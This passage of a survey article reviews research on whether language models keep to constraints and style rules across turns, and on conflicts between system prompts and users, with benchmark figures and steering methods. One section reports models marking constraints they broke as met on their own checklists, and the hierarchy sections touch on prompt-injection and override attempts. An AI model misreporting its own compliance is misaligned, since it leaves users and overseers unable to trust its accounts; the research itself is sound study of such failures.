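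*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026), a revised version of *Models Recall What They Violate*, tested seven models on 38 research briefs. Each brief had five to eight firm constraints, such as a limit on resources, along with a list of forbidden approaches. Over six turns, the user pressed for changes such as "Make it more novel" or "Add one more component". After each of the first five turns, Kruthof made a separate copy of the conversation and asked the model there to restate the constraints.

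Every model could restate the constraints almost perfectly. The main measure was the share of conversations in which a model restated the constraints correctly but broke or stretched at least one in its final proposal. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, this share ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, it ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%. The share depends heavily on the judge, but with either one, GPT-5.4 did best and pressure from the user made adherence worse.

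The higher figures are less alarming than they sound because they include any proposal that stretches a single constraint. Even Llama 3.3 70B failed to meet only about 15% of individual constraints. However, human readers found outright violations that the judge model had missed, with at least one in 7.7% of proposals written in a single turn and in 36.6% of those written under pressure.

The brief stayed in the model's input throughout, as a system prompt does, so the restatements test whether the model can find the rules when asked, not whether it can remember them without the text. Lost information therefore can't explain these failures, but weaker attention to the rules still could, because a direct question about the rules draws attention to them in a way that a request to make the proposal more novel doesn't.

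Models were also poor at spotting their own failures. Kruthof asked them to include a checklist of the constraints with the final proposal. Five commercial models broke or stretched a constraint 282 times, and the constraint appeared on their checklists in 229 of those cases. The models marked it as met in 223 and never reported a problem. Asking an assistant whether it has kept to a style setting is therefore a poor way to check.

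These were research plans rather than style rules, and the user's requests conflicted with the brief. Something similar can happen with style, for example when a user who asked for short answers keeps asking for more detail.

### Reminders and corrections

If a model can find a rule but doesn't apply it, repeating the rule just before the reply should help. *MMMT-IF* (2024) is a benchmark of conversations about images, each with up to six instructions. Repeating all the instructions at the end of the input raised the average score by 22.3 points. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 0.473 to 0.739 and Claude Sonnet from 0.771 to 0.974, where 1 is perfect. The paper concludes that the models' main difficulty was retrieving the instructions, not following them.

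The average score on the benchmark's strictest measure, which tests whether a model reliably follows every instruction, rose from 0.16 to 0.43. Even with the rules in their immediate context, these 2024 models failed that measure more than half the time.

Reminders had much smaller effects in Mittal's comparison, where the rules and the reminder were in the same message. This fits the idea that reminders help when the rules appeared much earlier in the conversation, and that repeating a rule the model has just read adds little.

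*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder) telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, 14 from each side. After every four messages, four judge models scored the student's symptoms from 0 to 54, which gave seven checkpoints per conversation.

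Without any help, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so the student had nearly stopped showing symptoms by the end. The researchers tried three remedies:

- a two-sentence reminder to keep to the persona in the system prompt
- the whole persona description again
- a correction that another model wrote for the occasion, naming the symptoms that had faded or become too strong

They sent the first two either on a fixed schedule or only when the score had moved far enough from its starting point. They sent the correction only when the score had moved. All the remedies could take effect only after the second checkpoint, so the main result is how much they slowed the decline from then on:

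| Remedy | Timing | Reduction in the later rate of decline | Score at first checkpoint | Score at last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 27.5 | 7.6 |
| Short reminder | Fixed | 22% | 26.9 | 10.9 |
| Short reminder | When needed | 27% | 26.6 | 10.6 |
| Whole persona | Fixed | 35% | 26.3 | 13.2 |
| Whole persona | When needed | 38% | 26.2 | 12.9 |
| Specific correction | When needed | 87% | 26.6 | 18.9 |

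Over the whole conversation, the score fell by 7.7 points with corrections and 19.9 without, which is about 61% less. This reduction is smaller than the 87% figure because much of the fall happened before the first correction. Repeating the whole persona reduced the total fall by about a third.

Intervening only after the student had drifted gave no consistent advantage over intervening on a fixed schedule. It didn't save messages either, because the models drifted so often that the software usually intervened at least three times. An operator who wants to repeat a system prompt could therefore do so on a schedule, without monitoring for drift.

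The software removed each added message from the conversation after one reply, and the benefit seems to have worn off almost at once. On the fixed schedule, the score hardly changed between checkpoints when the software had repeated the persona or sent the reminder, but fell by an average of about five points when it hadn't. That average includes the early fall, before any message could be sent. These results suggest repeating an instruction before every reply rather than occasionally. In a follow-up, the score fell only slightly less from start to finish with five messages than with three, but both schedules included a message just before the last checkpoint, so the comparison was unlikely to show much difference.

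The specific correction's score may be inflated because the model that wrote the correction was given the judges' ratings for each of the 18 symptoms, and the same ratings were then used to measure the correction's success. Leins and colleagues call this result exploratory, partly for this reason.

The percentages also may not carry over to a rule such as "no bullet points", because the trial tested simulated students rather than style settings. An ADHD persona affects what the student talks about as well as how, and the student may simply have run out of mishaps to describe.

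Corrections did not reliably help in Kruthof's experiments. In one, a monitoring model named the broken constraints after each turn, which lowered the failure rate of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by about 26 points but had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen3-235B. In another, the model had to go back over the brief after the second and fourth turns. The failure rate fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama. In Kruthof's conversations the user kept pushing against the constraints, while the friend in the school conversation only asked sympathetic questions. A correction probably works better when the next message doesn't push against it.

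### Rebuilding the conversation

An operator can shorten the conversation instead of adding reminders to it. The system Hong and colleagues tested builds a new input before every reply. A small classifier picks out user messages that contain lasting rules and keeps them at the front. The system then compares each earlier exchange with the new question. It includes the most relevant exchanges in full, compresses the model's replies in others, and leaves out the rest.

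On the test of lasting rules, this method raised the adherence score of Mistral 7B, a small open model, from 5.76 with the full conversation to 8.18. Without the separate store of rules, the score was 1.95, far lower than with the full conversation. A search for text relevant to a question about sport discards a rule such as "start every reply with O" because the two have no words in common.

In a separate test, the classifier found 89% of the lasting rules, and 62% of the messages it picked out were such rules. Missing a rule did more harm than storing an ordinary message by mistake. The score fell to about 2.0 when the researchers deliberately left out all the rules, but stayed at about 7.7 when they added an ordinary message to the store.

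A product with a settings page doesn't have this problem, because the text containing the standing rules is already identified. It can keep the system prompt and drop old replies that no longer matter. In very long conversations, Hong and colleagues' system also cut the average waiting time from 27.3 to 9.4 seconds. It was slightly slower than the ordinary method and no better in two-turn conversations, which had too little text to remove.

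Dropping text is risky because a user may refer back to a reply that the software has left out. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their relevance search can miss such references. They tested models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Larger models may handle a full conversation better and so gain less from a shorter one.

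## Which style wins when the system prompt and the user disagree?

An assistant may also depart from its usual style because the user asks for a different one. A company's system prompt might call for short answers while a customer wants a long one. An instruction hierarchy determines which instruction the assistant should follow when the system prompt, the user and other text conflict. The version that Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2024 ranks the system prompt first, then the user's messages, then the earlier conversation, and finally the output of tools such as web searches.

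The hierarchy is mainly a security measure. A bank's chatbot shouldn't reveal a password just because a user tells it to, and an assistant that summarises an email shouldn't obey commands hidden in it. Researchers often test the hierarchy with formatting conflicts, because a program can check which instruction the assistant followed. These tests assume that the system prompt should take priority, which is debatable when the conflict is only about formatting, such as whether to use bullet points.

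### Format rules in IHEval

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IHEval*, gave 13 models nine tasks, two of which test format rules. For these two, they split IFEval prompts into the format rules and the request itself, then compared three settings:

- reference: the rules and the request are together in one user message
- aligned: the rules are in the system prompt, and the user asks for nothing incompatible
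- conflict: the rules are in the system prompt, and the user adds rules that contradict them

One of the tasks has a single turn. The other adds an earlier exchange, so the model answers a follow-up message. In the conflict setting, a reply earns credit only for following the system prompt. These are the scores for five models, averaged over strict and loose versions of the check:

| Model | One turn: reference | Aligned | Conflict | Two turns: reference | Aligned | Conflict |
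|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.0 | 85.6 | 49.5 | 86.5 | 86.8 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2 72B | 81.4 | 82.1 | 35.8 | 85.0 | 81.3 | 39.5 |
| Mistral Large | 83.6 | 81.7 | 25.2 | 85.2 | 87.1 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.3 | 82.9 | 14.3 | 88.4 | 76.6 | 24.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 80.9 | 68.4 | 10.8 | 83.9 | 69.5 | 21.1 |

The system prompt and the user don't conflict in the reference and aligned settings, so the gap between them is the effect of moving a rule from the user's message to the system prompt. GPT-4o lost 3.4 points on the single-turn task and none on the other. Claude 3 Sonnet lost more than 12 points on both, so with that model a format rule worked noticeably better in the user's message than in the system prompt, even when the user said nothing against it.

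All five models did much worse when the user contradicted the system prompt. But GPT-4o followed its system prompt far more reliably in some of IHEval's other conflicts. It scored 99.7 on a text-classification task where the user asked for something else, and 91.2 on a task where the user tried to get past a password check. It may have learned that users can choose the format but not whether they get access to a protected system. That explanation doesn't fit Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 6.2 and 24.4 on the same two tasks and followed the user in almost every conflict.

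IHEval also takes marks off an assistant that asks which of two contradictory formats the user wants. Many people would consider that question sensible, but it loses marks because Zhang and colleagues regard it as treating both instructions as equals. The loose check, however, allows a brief opening line that explains why the assistant is following its system prompt.

### Six pairs of contradictory rules

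*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025), also from February 2025, tested simpler conflicts. It combined 100 everyday writing tasks with six pairs of conflicting rules, such as English or French, all capitals or all lowercase, and at least 300 words or fewer than 50. Each pair was tested twice, swapping which rule was in the system prompt and which was in the user's message, for a total of 1,200 test cases. Without the swap, a model that tends to write long answers would seem obedient whenever the system prompt required them.

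The six models followed a single rule 74.8% to 90.8% of the time when nothing contradicted it. When the user asked for the opposite, an average of 9.6% to 45.8% of replies, depending on the model, met only the system prompt's rule. The remaining replies did not all follow the user, because a reply can break both rules. For example, a 150-word reply satisfies neither a minimum of 300 words nor a maximum of 50.

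Models followed the system prompt over the user more often when its wording was firmer. When Geng and colleagues added "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt, GPT-4o's rate of following it on short prompts rose from 47.0% to 63.8%, and Llama 70B's rose from 14.2% to 31.7%. On longer, more realistic prompts, GPT-4o gained only about five points.

Models rarely mentioned the contradiction to the user. The share of replies that did ranged from 0.1% for a Qwen model to 20.3% for Llama 70B. Even when models mentioned it, they didn't consistently follow one rule. In such replies, Llama 70B followed only the system prompt 30.7% of the time and only the user 37.7%. GPT-4o almost never followed the user after mentioning the conflict, but about half of those replies followed neither rule.

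### Smaller drops in SysBench and IH-Benchmark

Qin and colleagues found a much smaller effect in SysBench. GPT-4o met every relevant constraint in 71.4% of its replies to messages that contradicted the system prompt and in 77.8% of its replies to other messages. GPT-4 Turbo did equally well on both, while the small open model GLM-4-9B fell from 48.3% on other messages to 28.4% on contradictory ones.

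GPT-3.5 did better on misaligned messages (47.7%) than on aligned ones (41.9%). Qin and colleagues suggest that it was especially aware of the system prompt's priority. Another explanation is the scoring, since a reply to an aligned message has to satisfy both the system prompt and the user, while a reply to a misaligned one has to satisfy only the system prompt. A misaligned message can therefore be an easier test, and GPT-4o's drop of 6.4 points may understate how much the conflict itself lowered its score.

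SysBench also includes conflicts that aren't about format, such as messages asking for things that the system prompt tells the assistant to refuse. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) found in *IH-BENCHMARK* that models follow limits on subject matter better than limits on format. Their benchmark, from the security company HiddenLayer, contains 499 conflicts between the system prompt and the user. They ran each one five times on 32 model configurations, some of which are the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

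On average, the system prompt won 84.6% of the time. The figure was 93.8% for rules on topics and on what the assistant may say about a brand, and 84.5% for rules on language, wording and structure. These are the format results for six of the configurations:

| Model | System prompt's format rule followed |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.7% |
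| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 77.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 62.0% |

The best of these models score far above GPT-4o's 50% in IHEval. Newer training probably accounts for much of the difference, but the two benchmarks use different conflicts, so we can't tell from these scores exactly how much models have improved.

User requests can conflict with the system prompt directly or indirectly. If the system prompt bans the word "example", a direct request tells the assistant to say it. An indirect request is an ordinary question that invites the banned word, such as asking what "e.g." means in English, with a couple of examples. Across all categories, models followed the system prompt in 85.8% of direct requests and 83.1% of indirect ones. A refusal can count as a pass when the rule is a prohibition, so an assistant could get full marks for declining to explain "e.g."

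McCauley and colleagues also varied how firmly the system prompt stated its rule. They wrote each of 99 conflicts at every level of firmness. Compliance averaged 78.3% when the system prompt stated the rule plainly, and 93.2% when it added clauses that closed loopholes and told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. A third version also prescribed the exact words of a refusal. Compliance with that version averaged 85.0%, but a reply counted as compliant only if it both obeyed the rule and used the prescribed refusal.

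The 15-point gain could mean that models give more weight to a rule that takes up more of the prompt. It could also mean that they treat a plain "answer in three bullet points" as a preference and the firmer version as a requirement. If so, some of the failures at the first level are reasonable guesses about what the operator wanted.

### What happens inside the model

A model that follows the user may have failed to detect the conflict, or it may have detected both rules and followed the user's. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, August 2026) looks for evidence of which happened in the models' internal activity. The study uses 41 pairs of contradictory rules on format and style, such as emoji or no emoji, hedged or direct answers, and a formal or casual tone. Programs check compliance with all of them. The tone check mostly measures how often a reply uses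 full forms like "do not" instead of contractions.

All eight models followed the rules at least 94% of the time when nothing contradicted them. In a conflict, they followed the system prompt between 10% and 96% of the time, depending on the model. These rates are averages over 25 combinations of wording, some of which include strong pressure to obey one side.

A useful control puts both rules in the user's message, one after the other, and records how often the first one wins. Balp-Straffon and colleagues subtract this from the system prompt's success rate with plain wording:

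$$\text{SAD} = P(\text{system prompt's rule wins}) - P(\text{same rule wins as the first of two in the user's message})$$

The System Authority Delta (SAD) measures how much more often a model follows a rule because it is in the system prompt, beyond any effect of coming first. If a model follows a rule over a conflicting one 55% of the time when the rule is in the system prompt, and 35% of the time when both rules are in the user's message and that rule comes first, the SAD is 20 points.

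The difference between putting a contradicted rule in the system prompt and putting it at the start of the user's message was 45 points for Gemma 4 31B and 20 for gpt-oss-20b. It was minus 29 for Llama 3.1 8B and minus 26 for Llama 3.3 70B, so for these models the rule was weaker in the system prompt. Gemma 3 27B scored close to zero, probably because its input format merges the system prompt into the user's turn, so the model has little to tell them apart.

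Balp-Straffon and colleagues then studied Llama 3.1 8B, which followed its system prompt least often. They recorded its activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the model to the next, just before it wrote the first word of each reply. A simple classifier predicted from these numbers which rule the reply would follow, with a balanced accuracy of 97%. A classifier given only which rules were in conflict, where each one appeared and how it was worded reached 80%.

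So the model's activations already contain strong information about the outcome before it starts writing. But as the researchers point out, any model that sometimes follows the system prompt and sometimes the user must encode the difference somewhere, so this doesn't mean the model represents the system prompt as the one that should take priority.

They also tried to change the outcome by adding a fixed direction v to the activations h at one layer:

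$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where α sets the strength. With a direction averaged from four kinds of conflict, the share of coherent replies that followed the system prompt rose from 13.2% to 53.0%. The direction that best separated the two outcomes in the activations raised it only to 15.6%, so a good predictor of the outcome isn't necessarily a good way to change it.

The method had side effects. In one conversation about how to save money, the system prompt required the present tense and the user wanted the past tense. The altered model answered in the future tense with a gloomy list of things the user would "not be able to" do. The program counted this as a success for the system prompt because the answer contained no past tense. In one example, the researchers also applied the method in the opposite direction, and the model followed the user's format even more emphatically. The experiment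 covers one small model and four conflicts.

### Three bullet points or five?

Suppose a system prompt requires three bullet points, and the user asks for five tips on sleeping better, each in its own bullet. Five bullets would count as a failure under the benchmarks. Whether that is fair depends on who wrote the rule and why.

Suppose the operator's app shows each answer on a card that fits three bullets and cuts off the rest. If the system prompt sets a limit of three bullets and a user asks for five tips, the assistant should follow the system prompt, because the user would see only three anyway. A good assistant would choose the three most useful tips and say that the app can't show more.

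If nothing in the app depends on the number, and the operator picked three because most customers like short lists, the operator would probably be happy for the assistant to give five to a customer who wants them. Geng and colleagues give a similar example of how conflicts arise naturally in real products. A system prompt sets up an assistant that writes concise emails, and the user asks for a detailed project update. The operator probably wouldn't want the assistant to refuse the detail.

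In the third case, the user wrote the three-bullet rule in their own custom instructions last month. Both instructions come from the same person, and the newer one is more specific. The request updates the earlier rule, so there is no conflict between authorities for a hierarchy to resolve. Zhang and colleagues recognise this limit. They designed IHEval for products whose users can't change the system prompt, and they expect conflicts to be rarer where users can.

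| Origin of the three-bullet rule | Bullets the user should get | Benchmark's verdict on five bullets |
|---|---|---|
| The operator, whose app can show only three | Three | Failure, rightly |
| The operator, as a default | Five | Failure, wrongly |
| The user, in their own settings | Five | Failure, wrongly |

The model might receive the same words in all three cases. The input then doesn't determine the correct answer, so even a perfect model would have to guess.

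A little algebra shows how far this can distort a ranking. Let f be the share of conflicts in which the system prompt's rule is fixed, a the chance that an assistant follows the system prompt in those, and b the chance that it follows the user in the others. The benchmark's score B and the share of conflicts that the assistant resolves correctly, C, are

$$B = f a + (1-f)(1-b) \qquad\qquad C = f a + (1-f)\,b$$

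If 30% of rules are fixed, an invented figure, the results for three simple assistants are:

| Assistant | Benchmark score | Conflicts resolved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the system prompt | 100% | 30% |
| Always follows the user | 0% | 70% |
| Follows whichever should win | 30% | 100% |

The ideal assistant scores 30% on the benchmark. Training a model to score higher would make it worse for most of these users. The benchmark would be a good guide if nearly all rules were fixed, but the score doesn't measure what share of them are.

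### Who should control style?

When the model can't tell what kind of rule it has, following the operator is often defensible. The operator is responsible for the product and may know something the user doesn't, such as that a program processes the replies or a speech system reads them aloud. Breaking such a product usually does more harm than giving a user fewer tips than they asked for.

This can be put as a cost comparison. Let p be the chance that the rule is fixed, L the cost of wrongly overriding it, and K the cost of wrongly refusing the user. The assistant should keep to the system prompt when

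$$pL > (1-p)K, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{K}{K+L}$$

If overriding a fixed rule is four times as bad as frustrating a user, the assistant should follow the system prompt whenever there is more than a 20% chance that the rule is fixed. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

The case for following the user is strongest when the rule affects only how easily that person can read the answer. Someone who finds dense paragraphs hard to follow has a better reason to want bullet points than most operators have to forbid them. The security argument for the hierarchy is also weak here, since the worst outcome is usually a badly formatted reply. An operator whose software needs exactly three bullets can say so in the system prompt, or have a program check the reply before displaying it.

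### Judge models split too

IF-RewardBench, the collection of human-checked replies for testing judge models, includes a conflict much like the one above. The system prompt requires exactly three bullet points, four sections and at least two words in capitals. The user asks for a blog post about writing skills, with exactly five bullet points, two sections and no words in capitals. Of the two replies, one follows the system prompt completely and the other follows the user.

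Wen and colleagues report that three judges, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and GLM-4.6, all preferred the reply with five bullets, which the benchmark counts as wrong. Gemini 3 Flash listed each contradiction, then chose the reply that followed the user's latest request because that would be more useful in practice.

In the earlier example about a holiday, GPT-5-mini and GLM-4.6 also sided with the user, but Gemini 3 Flash sided with the system prompt, on the grounds that system prompts normally have the highest priority. Gemini 3 Flash had sided with the user about the bullet points. Neither system prompt included the operator's reason for wanting the format.

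Some of the disagreement with the benchmark is systematic. GLM-4.6 had the lowest score, −0.57, among the judges that tended to rank such replies backwards. Difficulty with the task alone would produce a score near zero, so GLM-4.6 seems to apply the opposite rule fairly consistently. Only Gemini 3 Flash (0.16) and GPT-5-mini (0.21) had positive scores, and both were low.

Wen and colleagues told their human checkers to delete "expired constraints", meaning rules from the system prompt or the earlier conversation that no longer apply to the current turn. By that standard, the user's newer request could make the bullet-point rule expire if the user had written both. The benchmark treats the rule as still in force because it gives the system prompt priority over the user.

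### What OpenAI and Anthropic let users change

OpenAI's published rules distinguish instructions by who wrote them and whether others may change them. *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*, an encyclopedia article, lists five levels of authority, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root rules are fixed, system instructions come from OpenAI's system messages, and developer instructions come from companies that build on OpenAI's models. Guidelines are defaults that context alone can override.

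The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that its user-level and guideline-level defaults will not suit everyone, and that users or developers can override them. Style is among the most flexible of these defaults. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Model Spec Evolves into Comprehensive Framework for AI Behavior*, a summary of OpenAI's March 2026 essay, context alone can shift tone and style, but changing something like truthfulness takes an explicit request from the user. Someone who writes casually might therefore get a casual reply without asking.

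That covers OpenAI's own defaults, but an operator's three-bullet rule is a developer instruction, which ranks above the user's request. If the five levels are read literally, the operator's rule wins, as it does in the benchmarks, even where the operator meant the number only as a default. The operator can avoid this by writing "three bullet points unless the user asks for more".

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* also sorts instructions by author, naming three "principals" whose wishes Claude has to weigh: Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and users. Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, which Lawfare quotes, states that if a person explicitly asks for minimal formatting, or for no bullet points, headers or bold text, "Claude should always format its responses without these things as requested."

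Here Anthropic is the operator of its own product, and it uses the system prompt to give users' instructions priority. The quoted rule covers only requests for less formatting, and it doesn't apply to other companies that build on Claude. Anthropic also warns in *Claude's Constitution* that training is imperfect and that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document.

OpenAI is more direct about a ChatGPT user's own settings, stating on its help page that instructions in a conversation can change the chosen personality. A user who has picked the Efficient personality and then asks for a long, chatty explanation should get one. IHEval's scoring would mark that reply as a failure. OpenAI doesn't say on the help page how long such a change lasts, so a user can't tell from it whether the next reply will be brief again.

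### Designing a fairer test

In a fair test, the system prompt would state who set each rule and whether the user may override it. The user would make the same request every time, so only those facts could explain a difference between replies. The test would then add another turn to check what happens to the old style.

With the three-bullet rule, the versions could look like this:

| The system prompt states | The user says | Correct reply | Correct reply to the next request for tips |
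|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's app can show only three bullets | "Give me five this time" | Three, with a brief explanation | Three |
| The operator prefers three, but users may change this | "Give me five this time" | Five | Three |
| The user chose three in their settings | "Give me five this time" | Five | Three |
| The user chose three in their settings | "Use five from now on" | Five | Five |

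An assistant that always follows the system prompt would immediately fail the last three rows. One that always follows the latest request would fail the first row, and it would also fail the second and third at the next turn if it kept using five. Only an assistant that uses the stated facts would pass every row.

The final column matters to anyone who relies on a setting. If one request for a longer list permanently changes the style, the user has to restore it by hand. If the assistant goes back to three items after the user has said "from now on", the user has to repeat the request in every message. SEQUOR, the 50-turn benchmark in which a user replaces the rule every ten turns, tests lasting changes but not temporary exceptions. McCauley and colleagues limited their tests to a single user message, partly because tests with more messages would have to specify how authorised instructions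 are updated.

The older benchmarks supply most of the controls such a test would need. IHEval's reference setting shows whether the model can produce the format at all. Swapping the rules, as Geng and colleagues did, would control for a model's tendency to write longer lists. Placing both instructions in the user's message, as Balp-Straffon and colleagues did, would show whether the system prompt has any special effect.

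Researchers should report separate rates for fixed rules, for rules that users may change, and for the return to the old style, because an average could hide a model that is rigid or one that gives way too easily. They could also keep some prompts that omit who set the rule, and report how often the model follows the system prompt or the user without counting either answer as an error.

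## Does a style setting change only what it should, by the right amount?

A pass-or-fail test of whether a reply is simpler or friendlier can miss two faults in a style setting. The change may be the wrong size, as when a user asks for slightly simpler language and gets a text written for six-year-olds. The setting may also change something else, as when a request for a friendlier tone makes every answer longer.

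*Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) prompted models for one style at a time and compared the replies on other qualities. Asking for an "outgoing" or "expert" style typically made replies longer in more than 70% of comparisons. "Concise" and "efficient" both made replies shorter, but concise replies won only 23.2% of comparisons on helpfulness and 25.6% on expertise, while efficient ones won 33.8% and 37.8%. Two style words that look interchangeable can therefore have noticeably different effects. Some of the loss may not be real, since a longer answer can look more expert without being so.

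### Rewriting as movement

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured both faults together. They asked models to rewrite texts and treated four properties as the axes of a space: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary, and length. Programs measure all four, so a judge model's mistakes can't affect the scores. Reading difficulty, for example, is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

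$$\text{grade} = 0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The formality score depends on parts of speech. Nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles raise it, while pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections lower it.

The researchers scaled each axis so that the range from 0 to 1 covers the middle 95% of values in a collection of 8,303 news articles, novel extracts, Reddit posts and television synopses. On that scale, reading difficulty runs from grade 2.8 to grade 12.9, and length from 78 to 1,509 words.

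Let z₀ be the position of the original text, z* the position the user asked for, and ẑ the position of the rewrite. The requested movement is d = z* − z₀ and the obtained movement is m = ẑ − z₀. The steering error is the distance between the requested and obtained positions:

$$E = \lVert z^* - \hat{z} \rVert = \lVert d - m \rVert$$

Chang and colleagues split this error into two parts. Miscalibration is movement that goes too far or not far enough in the requested direction. Their measure of side effects, which they call orthogonality, is the share of the movement at right angles to the request:

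$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{|\,d \cdot (d - m)\,|}{\lVert d \rVert^2} \qquad\qquad \text{side effects} = \frac{\lVert m - \frac{m \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert^2}\, d \rVert}{\lVert m \rVert}$$

Miscalibration is 0 if the text moved exactly as far as the user asked and 1 if it didn't move at all. The side-effect score is 0 if all of the movement was along the requested direction and 1 if none of it was.

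One of the study's rewrites shows how the parts separate. The model had to make a text less formal, and it did so with phrases such as "all like super angry at this guy". The formality score fell by 17.3 points, which is 0.60 on the scaled axis. But the filler words stretched the average sentence from 23 words to 33, which raised the reading grade from 9.9 to 12.6, or 0.27 on its axis. Suppose the user had wanted formality to fall by 0.50 and reading difficulty to stay the same:

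| | Formality | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Requested movement | −0.50 | 0 |
| Obtained movement | −0.60 | +0.27 |

Then

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{0.10}{0.50} = 0.20 \qquad \text{side effects} = \frac{0.27}{\sqrt{0.60^2 + 0.27^2}} \approx 0.41 \qquad E = \sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.27^2} \approx 0.29$$

A pass-or-fail check for "less formal" would pass this rewrite. The readability formula only counts words and syllables, so it can't show whether slang in long sentences is really harder to read. When a small judge model chose whether the original or the rewrite was more formal, its choice matched the formality score 73% of the time.

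### Larger models get the amount right more often

The main test had 64 texts with 32 requests each. Every request changed three of the four properties, using "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones. The scoring used equally coarse steps, so a model didn't have to guess the exact number behind "slightly".

Median steering error was 0.770 for positions chosen at random, 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.429 for GPT-4.1. Larger models came closer to the requested size of change, with median miscalibration of 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects improved much less, and the best median was 0.718, from Llama 3.3 70B. The side-effect score is the sine of the angle between the requested and obtained movements, so 0.718 means the text moved at least 46 degrees away from the requested direction.

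Many users would find this less bad than it sounds. Each request involved three properties, so a rewrite also scored badly if it changed those three in the wrong proportions, even if it left the fourth unchanged.

When asked to change reading difficulty, with no mention of formality, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make texts more formal as it made them harder to read. Its median error was 0.404 when reading difficulty and formality had to move in the same direction and 0.535 when they had to move in opposite directions. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models showed the same pattern. A request for "simple but formal" text is therefore harder to follow than one for "simple and casual" text, although each instruction is easy enough alone.

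Telling the model that it "MUST not change anything else" didn't prevent side effects. For Llama 3.1 8B, replacing that warning with concrete editing tips reduced miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects remained severe.

### More attempts and more training

Chang and colleagues then tried best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n versions and a program keeps the one closest to the target. With four versions, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median error of 0.404, lower than any model achieved in a single attempt. But each further doubling of n reduced the error by at most 0.031. The model could produce good rewrites but rarely did, so finding them took many attempts.

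They also trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning, with the steering error as a penalty. This experiment used only reading difficulty and formality, and each request changed one of them. The average results on new texts were:

| Version | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
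| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce the whole error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

The untrained model's miscalibration was about the same as if it had returned every text unchanged. It did return the text unchanged for 13.2% of requests, and because an unchanged text has no side effects, its side-effect score of 0.147 looks better than it should. Training on miscalibration and side effects together stopped the copying and made the size of the change far more accurate, while side effects stayed about the same. Training on either one alone made the other worse.

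The trained model also handled natural pairings, such as harder and more formal, about as well as unusual ones. The gap in side effects between them shrank from 0.114 to 0.005, mostly because side effects for natural pairings rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while those for unusual pairings fell only from 0.330 to 0.317. The smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that the model controls the two properties independently.

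### A dial for how strongly to follow

Developers can give a model a control for how strongly it follows an instruction, instead of training it to hit a target. Product controls allow little adjustment; ChatGPT's, for example, have only three positions. *DIAL* instead sets the strength with a number, α, called the adherence level.

The method builds on classifier-free guidance, combining the model's next-word probabilities with and without the instruction:

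$$\pi_\alpha \propto \pi_{\text{without}}^{\,1-\alpha}\;\pi_{\text{with}}^{\,\alpha}$$

At α = 1, the formula is the same as ordinary prompting. Lower values weaken the instruction's effect and higher values exaggerate it. Suppose the instruction is to write like Shakespeare and the next word must be "thou" or "you". If the model picks "thou" 2% of the time without the instruction and 50% of the time with it, the formula gives 12.5% at α = 0.5 and 98% at α = 2.

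Calculating both sets of probabilities for every word is slow. The researchers therefore trained a small add-on, called an adapter, to imitate the combined probabilities in a single pass. The adapter reads the instruction and the level, then adjusts the model's activations h at one layer. For each word it chooses a direction u and a threshold τ, and the main step is

$$h' = h + \max\bigl(0,\ \tau(\alpha) - u \cdot h\bigr)\,u$$

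This step pushes the activations just far enough to reach the threshold, so a word that already fits the style gets no push. A further step partly restores the activations' original size, which helps keep the text coherent. The adapter also works with instructions it was not trained on. Gemma 2 9B ran at 96% to 99% of its normal speed with the adapter.

On average, replies express a concept more strongly as the adapter's strength setting, α, increases. With an adapter trained on concepts such as Shakespeare, judge models scored how strongly replies expressed a concept, from 0 to 2. The average score rose smoothly from 0.20 at α = 0.5 to 1.42 at α = 2, compared with 1.29 for prompting alone. Stating the desired level in words, on the same scale, didn't give this fine control.

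As a replacement for a prompt, DIAL is weaker. These are results for Gemma 2 9B with an adapter trained on a wider range of instructions. The concept score combines expression, relevance to the request, and fluency:

| Method | Concepts, overall (0 to 2) | IFEval prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
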